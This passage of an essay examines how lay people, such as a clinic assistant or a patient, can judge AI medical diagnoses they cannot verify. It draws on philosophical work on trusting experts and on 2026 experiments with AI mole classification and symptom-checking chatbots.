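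Collins and colleagues argue that the scientists had defined the problem wrongly. They see it as a question about sheep farming on radioactive pastures, in which the farmers were experts by experience, though they had no certificates. According to Collins and Evans, the scientists needed enough interactional expertise in sheep farming to absorb what the farmers could tell them, and the farmers did not need to speak the language of radiation science.

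By analogy, patients have a sort of contributory expertise in their own history. They know which prescribed pills they actually take, when the pain began and what is normal for them, and some find errors in their medical records. Collins and Evans do not make this argument about patients' histories, but it follows their model closely. Patients can therefore contribute to oversight in a way the clinic assistant can't. An AI system that works from records will treat a wrong entry as fact, and the patient may be the only person who can identify the error.

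The same model limits what this knowledge covers. The parents in the MMR controversy knew when their child's symptoms had started. Collins and Evans do not dispute that such experience is vivid and painful, but they deny that it qualifies a parent to say what caused the symptoms. Similarly, a patient can correct the AI about when a rash appeared but have no better idea than the clinic assistant what the rash is. Some patients do learn the language of medicine. Collins and Evans think this interactional expertise played an important part in the success of the AIDS activists who changed how researchers tested treatments, although Steven Epstein, the sociologist who studied those activists, gives it less credit.

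## How lay people judge experts they cannot check

Most people who depend on specialists never learn their technical language. A patient whose dermatologist recommends removing a mole usually has no opinion about the mole and decides only whether to trust the dermatologist. Philosophers have argued since the 1980s about when such trust is reasonable and what can justify it. A clinic assistant who reads an AI's diagnosis of melanoma is in much the same position as the patient, but is also responsible for checking the diagnosis.

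### Good reasons without the evidence

*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) describes the patient's position in general terms. An expert, A, has evidence for a claim. A lay person, B, lacks that evidence but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons for the claim. B's reasons are about A, for instance that A has done the training and inquiry needed to answer the question. Hardwig argued that B's belief is then rational, even if B could not follow the evidence, because otherwise most beliefs in a complex society would be irrational, including those of scientists. He gave the example of a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone.

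Hardwig concluded from this that patients should not make their own diagnoses, even after reading up on the problem. A lay person may raise an objection, even a devastating one, but only someone with the expert's training can tell whether it is devastating. In the clinic, this would let the assistant refer a diagnosis but never override it. Hardwig made an exception for evidence that the expert is lying, has a stake in the answer or is giving in to pressure from colleagues.

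Hardwig gave less guidance for a patient whose two doctors disagree. A patient who cannot find a way to rank the doctors must either suspend judgment or choose on a basis that Hardwig admitted was not rational.

### Goldman's five sources of evidence

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how a novice could justifiably trust one of two rival experts more than the other while remaining a novice. He listed five kinds of evidence the novice might use.

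The novice can listen to the experts' arguments. Goldman divided the statements in an argument into esoteric ones, which only people in the field can check (such as "the pigment forms an atypical network"), and exoteric ones, which anybody can check (such as "the patient is 72"). Most of what matters in an expert's argument is esoteric, so a novice can seldom accept the conclusion on the argument's merits. Goldman suggested that the novice can still learn something from how each expert handles objections. If one expert answers every objection and the other never manages to, the best explanation may be that the first knows more. He called this indirect argumentative justification and warned that it is delicate, because a well-coached witness can sound quick and assured without knowing much.

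The novice can also ask how many other experts agree with each rival expert, and what others in the field think of each one. Goldman counted degrees, accreditations and work experience as appraisals by others in the field, because established experts award them to people who have mastered what they regard as the basics.

Outsiders can often discover interests and biases more easily. Goldman cited a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-funded studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A reader who understands nothing about the drugs can use those figures to decide how far to discount a company's study.

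Goldman thought the fifth source, the experts' track records, might be the best. Novices can check some of an expert's past answers because a statement can be esoteric at one time, when only experts can judge it, and exoteric later, when anyone can. Only an astronomer can predict today that there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a certain date in 2130, but anyone there on that date can see whether it happens. Someone who cannot repair an air conditioner can still see whether a repair worked. A mechanic or doctor who is repeatedly right about which of many possible remedies will work is unlikely to be guessing. Once novices have identified a few experts this way, they can reasonably extend some trust to the people those experts train or recommend.

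Software faults fit this account well, since a user who cannot read code can still see that the program no longer crashes. Medicine fits it less well because many patients recover without treatment. Goldman therefore specified that a treated system should recover faster than untreated ones, and one patient's recovery can't show that.

### When agreement adds nothing

Goldman's analysis of agreement is the most exact part of his paper. Let H be the hypothesis that a mole is a melanoma, and suppose that expert X believes H. How much this should move the novice depends on how much likelier X is to believe H when it is true than when it is false:

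P(X believes H | H) / P(X believes H | not H)

If a second expert, Y, also believes H, the novice should multiply that ratio by another one:

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and not H)

Suppose expert X diagnoses melanoma in 80% of melanomas and 20% of harmless moles. That diagnosis is four times as likely for a melanoma as for a harmless mole, so it would take a novice from even odds to 80% confidence. If a second expert, Y, believes whatever X believes, Y's agreement adds nothing, because Y would agree whether X was right or wrong. The same is true if Y follows X only 60% of the time but does so equally often when X is right and when X is wrong. Goldman called such a person a non-discriminating reflector. But if Y examines the mole separately and is as accurate as X, Y's agreement raises the odds by another factor of four, to 16 to 1, and the novice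 can be about 94% confident.

A second expert who agrees with the first adds evidence if they studied the first expert's reasons and looked hard for faults, because they might have caught a mistake. A novice who counts how many experts agree therefore also needs to know how they came to agree. Goldman, for example, said he would not trust creationists over evolutionary biologists even if there were more creationists.

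### A more hopeful view, and a more cautious one

Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, argued that anyone with a high-school education and access to the web can usually judge whether to trust scientific testimony. She ranked sources of testimony on eight levels, from lay people, through scientists in other fields, to leaders of the relevant field. She also listed signs of dishonesty, such as conflicts of interest and selective use of data, and signs that a person evades criticism.

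One of those signs is what she called dialogic irrationality, which means repeating a claim after a public refutation without responding to the refutation. In her example, someone who rejects evolution says that there are no transitional fossils. A palaeontologist describes a series of fossils that leads from four-legged animals to whales, and the first speaker repeats that there are none. A listener who knows nothing about fossils can tell that this isn't a reply. However, if the speaker had falsely answered that two of the animals were reptiles, the listener could not have faulted the answer on this basis, because it would have had the form of a reply.

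Anderson advised lay people to suspend judgment until trustworthy experts reach a consensus and then to accept it, even if a few scientists dissent. She tried her criteria on climate change, where a short web search led to a 2004 survey of the research literature. Three quarters of the papers endorsed or assumed human-caused warming, a quarter took no position and none rejected it. Many Americans still doubted it, which she attributed to irresponsible media, politically segregated social circles and cultural values rather than to an inability to judge.

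Collins and Weinel are more cautious. In *Transmuted Expertise* (2011), they hold that people without sustained contact with a field cannot make its technical judgments and can rely only on transmuted expertise to choose between experts. Collins accepts that this sometimes works, as with whistle-blowers. But he warns citizens not to become too sceptical when they discover that scientists argue with each other (quoted in *Defending Expertise*, a review of one of his books in *Issues in Science and Technology*).

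### Does judging experts take expertise?

In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Levy (2024) accepts that Goldman's criteria are the right ones and that people already use them, but he denies that novices can apply them thoroughly enough to settle a serious dispute.

He goes through the criteria in turn. A well-prepared industry spokesman will often out-argue a real scientist. Agreement among experts counts only if it is independent enough, but scientists in every field have to rely on each other, and only an insider knows how much reliance is normal. Both sides of a lasting dispute can usually produce people with excellent credentials, and each can point to the other's vested interests, since academic scientists also need grants and prestige.

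Even track records can be hard to interpret. When new brake pads work, the driver learns that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not that the old ones needed replacing. The same problem affects any treatment for a disease that the patient may never have had. If a surgeon removes a mole and the patient stays well, that is no evidence that the mole was a melanoma, which only the laboratory's report on the tissue can show.

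Levy compares a novice who judges such questions to an epistemic trespasser, an expert who passes judgment in a field outside their own. If trained scientists are unreliable when they trespass, he argues, a novice is unlikely to do better. The criteria extend trust that people already have. Someone who trusts well-known universities will trust the professors they employ, and someone who trusts a network of climate sceptics will trust the experts it recommends. Both rely on credentials, without an independent way to check whether the source they first trusted is trustworthy.

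Levy concedes in a footnote that choosing between two answers arguably takes less expertise than working one out, because a novice can build on what the rival experts agree about. One of his reviewers proposed that novices look for long chains of training and citation, which real experts have and unreliable dissenters lack. Levy agrees that novices can spot cranks this way, but not sophisticated imitators who blame their isolation on gatekeeping.

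In the book chapter *Experts*, Grundmann accepts that lay people must begin with some trust, and proposes that they trust science as an institution. Under good conditions, science admits trained people, rewards criticism and lets them compete. A lay person can therefore treat membership of the scientific community as a sign of minimal expertise and then look for consensus within it, until there is evidence that the institution has broken down. This works only for people who trust the right institution, so it doesn't refute Levy, but most patients and clinic staff already trust it.

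Levy's argument is also strongest for disputes that someone has an interest in prolonging. He notes that disputes tend not to last when the record is easy to read. A clinic that compares its AI's results with laboratory reports is making such a record, and nobody is trying to obscure it. Levy proposes changing people's surroundings so that the signs they use to judge experts match reliability more closely. For diagnostic software, that would mean better public testing and labelling, which is mostly a job for regulators and hospitals.

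### What mock jurors notice

Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (*Non experts*, 2023) note that nobody has produced a systematic empirical account of how novices choose experts. They draw instead on the work of Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist who reviewed research on how people evaluate what others tell them. People consider a speaker's access to the facts, past accuracy, apparent diligence and support from the majority, which resemble Goldman's criteria. But they also check whether a message fits what they already believe. Grundmann argues that this check is a poor guide in specialised fields, where lay people often find true theories counterintuitive. A reviewer who relied on it would have been inclined to reject lupus as the explanation for the Boston patient's decline, because lupus was the surprising answer.

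Jurors routinely have to judge experts whose claims they cannot check, and psychologists have simulated this with mock jurors. In *Complex Scientific Testimony* (1996), Joel Cooper, Elizabeth Bennett and Holly Sukel showed participants a videotaped trial in which two scientists testified about whether industrial chemicals called PCBs could have caused the plaintiff's illness. Different participants saw simpler or more complex testimony, from an expert with stronger or weaker credentials. Stronger credentials made the expert more persuasive when the testimony was complex. Participants who saw the simpler testimony judged it mainly by its content, and credentials made little difference.

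Relying on credentials when the content is too hard to understand is roughly what Goldman would advise. But it means lay people stop judging the content in the cases where an error would be hardest to see.

Bradley McAuliff, Margaret Bull Kovera and Gabriel Nunez tested whether people notice errors in the content of an expert's testimony. In *Can Jurors Recognize Missing Control Groups, Confounds, and Experimenter Bias in Psychological Science?* (2009), 248 people eligible for jury service read about a simulated child sexual abuse case in which a defence expert described his own study of witness memory and suggestibility. Each participant read a version in which the study was sound, had no control group, had a confound (a second difference between the groups that could explain the result), or had an experimenter who could have biased the outcome. Participants rated the sound study higher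 in quality than the one with no control group, but not higher than the other two flawed studies.

The participants detected one of the three flaws, arguably the easiest to see because something was missing. The trials were fictional and about research methods, so they can't be used to estimate how often lay people would catch a wrong diagnosis. But the results suggest that Goldman was right to expect little from a novice's direct assessment of an argument.

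### The five sources applied to an AI

Goldman had human experts in mind, and each of his sources changes when the expert is a piece of software.

An AI can produce an argument for any diagnosis it gives. Indirect argumentative justification requires a rival argument for comparison, but the clinic assistant usually sees one explanation from one system. Researchers have tried to supply a rival by making AI systems debate each other. Without one, the assistant has to judge mostly by polish, the cue Goldman trusted least. Anderson's test for dialogic irrationality doesn't help much either, because a language model can produce what looks like a reply to almost any objection.

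An AI system's explanation may not describe how the system reached its answer. Marchal, Chan and colleagues note in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) that the reasoning current language models write out can be a plausible justification for an answer that was already fixed. They want AI systems to state the conditions under which a conclusion would no longer hold. This would help lay reviewers whenever they can check those conditions themselves. For example, a reviewer who reads "this result assumes a patient aged 27" can see that the assumption is wrong if the patient is 72.

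The assistant can easily check whether two AI systems agree by running the same photograph through a second program. How much their agreement should raise confidence depends on whether the programs misjudge the same moles. Suppose each is 95% accurate and gets 50 of 1,000 moles wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only 2 or 3 moles, and when they agree they will be right 99.7% of the time. But if developers trained them on similar images and the second program repeats 40 of the first one's 50 errors, they will agree on 980 moles and be wrong about 40 of them, so their agreement raises confidence only from 95% to about 96%.

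Real systems do share errors, as when the five AI systems all missed the same eight of 150 simulated consultations. If their errors had been independent, all five would have missed the same consultation less than once in 150 on average, even if each had the worst system's error rate of 33%. The cause may be similar training or cases that mislead everyone, including physicians, but Goldman's condition fails either way.

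Disagreement between the two programs is more useful, and an assistant can spot it without knowing any dermatology. In the example with 40 shared errors, the programs disagree about 20 moles, and the first program is wrong about 10 of them. An assistant who refers those 20 moles finds 10 errors, while a random audit of 20 moles would find 1.

An AI system's nearest equivalent to a credential is clearance by a regulator such as the FDA. Clearance shows that someone with relevant expertise has looked at evidence about the system, which the assistant could not have done. Grundmann cautions that human credentials mainly reflect past performance, and that a person who earned them may have since declined. An AI system's performance can also decline after clearance. Marchal and colleagues call for agreed thresholds of competence in each field, and tests supervised by experts, before AI systems are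 widely used.

The developer has an obvious interest in selling the product, and often pays for the studies of its accuracy. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, suggests that AI systems may have fewer conflicts of interest than human experts because they work without social or economic pressure. That may be true of the software, but not of the company that trains it. The gap between 5% and 38% in the cancer-drug studies is a good reason to look for a validation study that the developer didn't pay for.

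Validation studies are an AI's track record, and they are better in one respect than anything available for most doctors, because a hospital can run the same program on thousands of old cases whose outcomes it already knows. Levy observes that even he can tell when a chatbot has broken down, because it produces obvious nonsense or nothing at all. A wrong diagnosis in good English gives no such sign, so only counting outcomes will show how often the AI makes one.

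### Judging a system and judging a single diagnosis

Suppose the assistant investigates all of this and learns that the AI has clearance and that an independent hospital found it was right 95% of the time. The assistant now has good reason to trust the AI. But these facts are the same for every mole, so the assistant can't use them to tell the 50 wrong results in the next 1,000 from the 950 right ones.

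A reviewer who knows only facts of this kind has no reason to treat any one result differently from the rest. However many results the reviewer rejects, they will on average reject correct and incorrect ones at the same rate. Such a reviewer's overrides make a good system worse, and their referrals do no better than a random audit. The same facts are very useful for deciding whether the clinic should buy the system or stop using it.

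Grundmann draws a similar distinction for people, between being an expert and exercising that expertise in a particular judgment. An excellent scientist may hold a foolish view because of a bias or a stake in the matter. A lay person can sometimes spot the lapse from signs such as a doctor's exhaustion or financial stake in the treatment. Some diagnostic software reports a probability or sends uncertain cases for manual review, so Lange goes too far in arguing that AI systems lack such signs because they show no hesitation or self-doubt. But Marchal and colleagues report that language models tend to be overconfident, which makes their stated probabilities less reliable than they look.

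General evidence about an AI's accuracy can help a lay person judge a single diagnosis if a study breaks down its results by type of case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of the 1,000 moles are on the soles of the feet. The AI gets 35 of those right and 915 of the other 950, for an overall accuracy of 95%. An assistant who refers every mole on a sole sends 50 cases to the dermatologist, and 15 of them are errors. A random audit of 50 cases would find 2 or 3. This rule catches 30% of the AI's errors with a false-alarm rate under 4%, which is probably far better than lay people could do by judging the moles themselves. Overriding the AI on soles would still be wrong, because it is right 70% of the time there. The rule works only if someone has measured the AI's accuracy on soles and told the assistant.

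### Should an AI's verdict replace one's own reasons?

A reviewer who is less reliable than the AI has to decide what to do with their own opinion, a question philosophers had already debated about human authorities.

Scholars disagree about whether software can be an authority at all. Some hold that an authority must have beliefs and be able to communicate its reasons. According to Lange, Rico Hauswald takes a functional view, on which an authority only needs to be in a better position to supply reliable knowledge. Some AI systems may therefore qualify as "artificial epistemic authorities". The comparison between AI and human experts is also still disputed. In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) defend it against recent criticism by Boisseau. They say the comparison was meant to show only that an AI can be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an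 expert. They also say an AI might be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

Preemptionism is the view that an authority's verdict should replace one's own reasons. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends it for human authorities. The main argument for it is that if an authority is right more often than you are, you will do best by adopting its answers, and mixing in your own opinion will only lower your accuracy. Another argument, from Grundmann, is that once lay people recognise that an expert has more evidence and reasons better from it, they have reason to think that any departure based on their own reasons would be a mistake.

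Lange thinks preemptionism, the view that an authority's judgment should replace one's own reasoning, is risky when the authority is a person and riskier when it is an AI. An authority may not have considered everything the lay person knows. An AI's success can make users assume it has already considered a fact, so they never mention it. Many AI systems also give a verdict without usable reasons, so a doctor who gives up their own reasoning has nothing to replace it with. Lange proposes that the user treat the AI's output as a strong reason to weigh with others. The user would defer by default and reconsider in four situations: the question lies outside the field in which the AI was validated, there are signs of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable human or AI disagrees, or the user has evidence that the AI plausibly didn't consider.

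With a very reliable AI, the two views will often recommend the same answer. Suppose the assistant who rejects 40% of wrong diagnoses and 20% of right ones works with an AI that is right 95% of the time. When the assistant doubts a diagnosis, the chance that it is right falls to about 90%. When the assistant agrees, the chance rises to about 96%. Both figures are far above one half, so a preemptionist and someone who weighs the assistant's judgment against the AI's would both accept the AI's answer every time.

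The difference matters when the assistant can refer moles to a dermatologist. A strict preemptionist is 95% confident whether or not they have doubts, so they have no reason to refer one mole over another. Someone who gives weight to even a weak doubt will refer the moles with a 10% chance of error rather than those with a 4% chance. The track-record argument is therefore a good reason not to override the AI, but it doesn't show that a reviewer should ignore their doubts.

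Some of Lange's four situations are also easier for a lay person to recognize than others. The assistant can see that a second program disagrees or, if the label gives the age range, that a patient is younger than anyone in the validation study. Spotting recurring errors requires a record of outcomes. The patient is often best placed to supply evidence that the AI didn't consider. Grundmann's argument is weakest in this last situation, because an expert can have far more evidence than a patient and still lack the piece that matters, such as when the mole changed.

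## Experiments in which lay people judge AI diagnoses

A lay reviewer's doubts help in choosing which cases to send to an expert only if the reviewer doubts wrong diagnoses more often than right ones. Testing this takes an experiment, and *Nature Medicine* published two large ones in 2026. In one, lay people judged photographs of moles with an AI's diagnosis beside them. In the other, they described an illness to a chatbot and then said what they thought the illness was.

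### Judging moles with an AI's verdict

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025 preprint) recruited 623 people with no medical background through a survey website and Facebook groups. The journal version appeared on August 4, 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI.

Participants first read a short tutorial on the warning signs of melanoma, such as an irregular border and several colours, and practised on two images. Each then classified 12 photographs as showing either a melanoma or a harmless mole. Half of the images in the pool showed melanomas, and half came from patients with dark skin. The researchers chose each person's images so that the AI was right about exactly 10 of the 12, which was close to its normal accuracy.

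All participants saw the AI's verdict and its confidence. Some also saw one of three explanations: a heat map of the areas that had influenced the verdict, three similar images with the same diagnosis, or a few plain-language reasons written by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images. Some participants answered both before and after seeing the AI's verdict. The rest saw the verdict first and then reconsidered with it hidden.

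Participants judged 69.7% of the photographs correctly on their own and 75.8% with the AI's help. The AI alone scored 83.3%, so accuracy was lower when participants made the final decision than when the AI's answers were used directly.

Nearly all the participants' improvement was on harmless moles, where their accuracy rose by about 11 percentage points. Their accuracy on melanomas rose by half a point, which is indistinguishable from no change. In a clinic, this would mean fewer unnecessary operations but no increase in the number of cancers found.

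### How many errors the participants caught

At 83.3% accuracy, the break-even ratio of catch rate to false-alarm rate is 5. These participants ended up below the AI's accuracy, so they must have fallen short of that. Xu and colleagues did not publish a catch rate (c) or a false-alarm rate (f), but the overall accuracy ties the two together:

0.758 = 0.833(1 − f) + 0.167c

Solving for f gives roughly f = 0.09 + 0.2c. Even if the participants had caught all of the AI's errors, they would have had to reject 29% of its right answers to finish at 75.8%, so the ratio of c to f would be only 3.4.

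Xu and colleagues called participants "deferential" if their final answers were wrong on both images that the AI got wrong. Before seeing the AI's verdicts, deferential participants were right 65.8% of the time and the others 72.5%. If these averages cover the same people as the overall figure of 69.7%, about 42% of participants were deferential. The other 58% caught at least one of the AI's two errors, so the catch rate is between 29%, if they each caught one, and 58%, if they each caught both. The corresponding false-alarm rates are about 15% and 21%, which narrows the ratio of catch rate to false-alarm rate to between 2.0 and 2.8.

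That is close to the invented clinic assistant who rejected 40% of wrong diagnoses and 20% of right ones. In 1,000 photographs, the participants would correct between 48 and 97 of the AI's 167 errors and wrongly reject between 124 and 172 of its right answers. They were poor at overriding the AI, but their rejections could still help find its errors. If a dermatologist had reviewed the images they rejected, which were 17% to 27% of the total, the review would have found about twice as many errors as a random audit of the same size.

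People might reject the AI's diagnoses more freely if they knew an expert would look next, but nobody ran that version of the experiment. The result is still better than the theory of expertise would suggest for complete outsiders. The tutorial may be the reason, though Xu and colleagues had no untutored group for comparison. The photographs may also have helped. In the examples the researchers examined, people tended to do better than the AI when an image had atypical or unexpected features, and worse when the signs of disease were subtle.

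### What the explanations changed

The AI's explanations affected how often people followed it. The table shows the change in participants' accuracy, in percentage points, after they saw the AI's verdict.

| What participants saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
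| Language-model explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The language model's explanations have the best result in the last column only because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. If the first two columns stayed the same but the AI were less accurate, its advice would stop helping at nearly the same accuracy for all four displays, between 61% and 63%. The explanations seem to have made people follow the AI more, without making them much better at choosing when to follow it.

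The evidence that language-model explanations were worse than a bare verdict is modest. The difference was not statistically significant when cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong were tested separately. The wider gap between the gain from right advice and the loss from wrong advice was significant (p = 0.035).

The researchers gave GPT-4V the other AI's diagnosis, right or wrong, and asked it only to explain that diagnosis to a lay person. When the other AI had labelled an irregular but harmless mole a melanoma, GPT-4V's reasons included "The shape of one half does not match the other half". Xu and colleagues say that its explanations rarely described signs that weren't there, and more often applied vague criteria to features that were only partly present or hard to make out. A lay person who sees that the mole is a bit lopsided may become more convinced that it is a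 melanoma, because they don't know, as a dermatologist would, how lopsided a harmless mole can be.

Participants also seemed not to notice bad explanations. Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and usefulness. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, people who read the language model's text still gained 9 to 12 points more than people who got equally poor heat maps or similar images. MIT reports that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing. Orson Xu, the lead author, told Columbia DBMI that people with little experience may count the explanation as further evidence for the diagnosis.

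The way the researchers prompted GPT-4V may explain some of this. They told it to list only criteria it was certain of, and they acknowledge that the prompt may have encouraged a confident tone. A chatbot that pointed out features that didn't fit its diagnosis might mislead people less.

### Who deferred to the AI

The people who deferred were, on average, the weaker judges. This worries Xu and colleagues because the people who most need help are also the easiest to mislead. Part of the link, however, results from how deferring was defined. Each person saw only two AI errors, so someone could miss both and be counted as deferring without having followed the AI. A person who ignored the AI and was right 70% of the time would get both images wrong about 9% of the time, and a weaker judge would do so more often.

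Deferring was also reasonable for people who were right two times in three, because the AI was right five times in six. With the AI's help, the deferential participants were about as accurate as everyone else, but they caught none of the AI's errors.

Making people commit to an answer before seeing the AI's verdict had little effect. Their final accuracy differed by about half a percentage point from that of people who saw the verdict first. The share of deferential participants was about 8 percentage points higher when the verdict came first, but that difference was not statistically significant among lay people.

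### Describing symptoms to a chatbot

Most people who consult an AI have to explain the problem to it. Nobody had to in the mole experiment, because the AI already had the photograph. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, February 2026) tested what happens when people have to explain the problem themselves.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions, including gallstones, pneumonia and a bleed around the brain, and agreed on the right level of care for each. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions each scenario might indicate. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked each to imagine being the patient in up to two scenarios. Participants chose one of five responses, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions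 behind their choice.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three language models (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's.

When the researchers gave the models the full text of a scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using the models. The models alone chose the right care 56.3% of the time, and people using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group. All the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

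### Where the right answer got lost

Bean and colleagues also searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which makes it possible to see where the answers went missing.

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned in the conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
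| Named in the participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition about 26 percentage points less often in conversations with participants than on their own. Participants' final answers included one at least 34 points less often than the conversations did, so participants left out about half or more of the right suggestions they had received. Command R+ did worst on its own but mentioned a relevant condition most often when talking to people, so more medical knowledge did not make a model better at getting the facts from them.

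The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the participant's first message left out information that the model needed. Seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later, and the other nine never did. One person with the gallstones scenario didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

In another pair of conversations, two people told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised the first to lie down in a dark room and correctly told the second to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as an example of the model responding inconsistently to similar messages, but only the second person had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. The first had read the same scenario but had no way of knowing that this detail mattered, and a doctor would normally ask about it.

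The models also made mistakes, so the participants were only partly responsible for the loss at this stage. In two conversations, the models started with a correct suggestion but added wrong ones as the participant gave more details. In another, the model gave too much weight to the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the problem.

Relaying information between the patient and the AI seemed like mostly clerical work when the clinic assistant only had to photograph the right mole and pass on the result. It is much harder when the person has to decide which facts to give the AI. Patients know the facts, but unless the AI asks for them, they need medical knowledge to tell which ones would change the diagnosis.

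### Choosing among the chatbot's suggestions

Participants also had to evaluate what the chatbot suggested. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants named an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct. If they had picked at random from the models' suggestions, about 34% would have been correct, so their judgment added less than five percentage points. Assuming that everything on their final lists came from the chatbot, they were only about 1.2 times as likely to keep a correct suggestion as a wrong one.

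This result may understate what people could do. Participants were asked to explain their choice of care by naming the conditions they considered relevant, and they earned £2.25 for the whole task, so some may have read a correct suggestion and not bothered to write it down. But the scoring was generous, since one correct condition was enough and wrong ones were not penalized.

Some participants had sensible ways of checking the chatbot. One deliberately held back a symptom and later used it to test the conditions the model had suggested. Another noticed that Llama 3 had misunderstood the symptoms of a kidney stone and steered the conversation back to the right answer. By contrast, one participant explained their decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". On average, participants were more confident in their choice of care when it was right, so feeling uncertain may be a useful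 reason to ask for help.

Developers can't easily find these problems without recruiting people. When Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real participants did. The simulated patients also had trouble with different scenarios than the real participants did. Scores on medical exam questions did not predict the human results either.

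### Following advice too little

People in the mole experiment often followed the AI when it was wrong. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, a randomized trial of symptom checkers, the bigger problem was that people ignored good advice. Participants judged how urgently someone needed care, before and after consulting either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checking app. Accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada but barely changed with ChatGPT, from 54.8% to 54.2%. Participants who used ChatGPT also became worse at recognising cases that people could safely look after at home.

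Participants who had been wrong and got correct advice from Ada switched to the right answer in 63 of 170 cases. Those who had been right and got incorrect advice kept their answer in 21 of 29. In these 199 cases, either the participant's first answer or Ada's advice was right, but not both. Participants ended up right in 84 (42%). Following the app every time would have made them right in 170 (85%).

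Participants followed right advice 37% of the time and wrong advice 28% of the time, so they were slightly better than chance at telling the two apart, although 29 cases are too few to be sure. People trusted the AI to different degrees in this experiment and the mole experiment, but in both they were too poor at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones to match the accuracy of the AI alone.

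Following an app blindly would be a bad general policy, however, because some apps are less accurate than lay people. A review of earlier studies, *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, found that lay people chose the right level of care 47% to 62% of the time on average, and language models 58% to 70%. The average for symptom-checking apps ranged from 26% in one study to 88% in another.

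Two smaller pieces of evidence concern how much people like the advice they get. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) found that people trust AI-generated medical advice too much even when its accuracy is low (*People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*). In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten lay people and five physicians rated chatbots' answers to questions written in the style of a patient. The lay people rated all the models favourably, with little difference between them. They found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated those answers as more accurate and complete. They trusted answers from Gemini, Google's chatbot, more when physicians rated them as more accurate. Ten lay raters are too few to show which pattern is typical, but the ChatGPT ratings suggest that the answers lay people find clearest are not always the most accurate.

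### Would newer models change the results?

Xu and colleagues collected their data from lay people in spring 2024, and Bean and colleagues collected theirs that autumn, so both used models that are now far behind the best. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests, but say it is unclear whether people using them would do better.

In *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) responded to an earlier test in which ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of emergencies. They objected that the test had forced the chatbot to choose one of four letters and prevented it from asking questions. They ran 17 scenarios on five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, both in that exam format and as patient-style messages, and attributed the failures to the format. They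 did not test what a worried person would type or do with the reply.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that most tests start after someone has already done the hardest part, which is turning the patient's problem into a tidy description. It calls what goes missing before that point the "preformulation gap". It also cites the same ChatGPT Health evaluation, which found that in borderline cases the odds of a changed recommendation were about 12 times as high (plausible range 4 to 37) when the message said that family or friends had played down the symptoms. Most of the changes were towards less urgent care. A lay person who faithfully passes on a relative's reassurance may get worse advice as a result.

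A newer model could recover much of what Bean's participants left out by asking, for example, whether a headache came on suddenly. It is less clear that a better model would stop people from dropping correct suggestions, though it could help by making fewer wrong ones.

### Deciding for oneself and supervising a system

None of these experiments put a lay person in the clinic assistant's position. Bean's participants pretended to be patients, so they were not in pain or frightened, and they could not use what they knew about their own bodies. They worked towards an answer with a chatbot, whereas the clinic assistant receives a finished diagnosis. The clinic assistant also has less to describe, because the camera records how the mole looks, but could still fail to mention that it has changed since March.

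The mole experiment comes closer to testing oversight, but participants were asked about the mole, not whether the AI's answer should stand. They did not know the patient's age or history, and their answers did not affect any patient's care. They also could not refer an image to anyone, although Xu and colleagues note that lay people usually have to judge whether a mole needs medical attention.

The experiment's mix of cases also differed from a clinic's. Half of the moles were melanomas, and the AI was wrong about one in six. In a clinic, most moles are harmless, and an assistant whose AI is 95% accurate will see an error about once in 20 moles. After a run of correct results, the assistant may stop looking for errors. Even an assistant who stayed alert and did as well as Xu's participants would be only two to three times as likely to reject a wrong diagnosis as a right one. That is enough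 for referring doubtful moles but far too little for overriding that AI.

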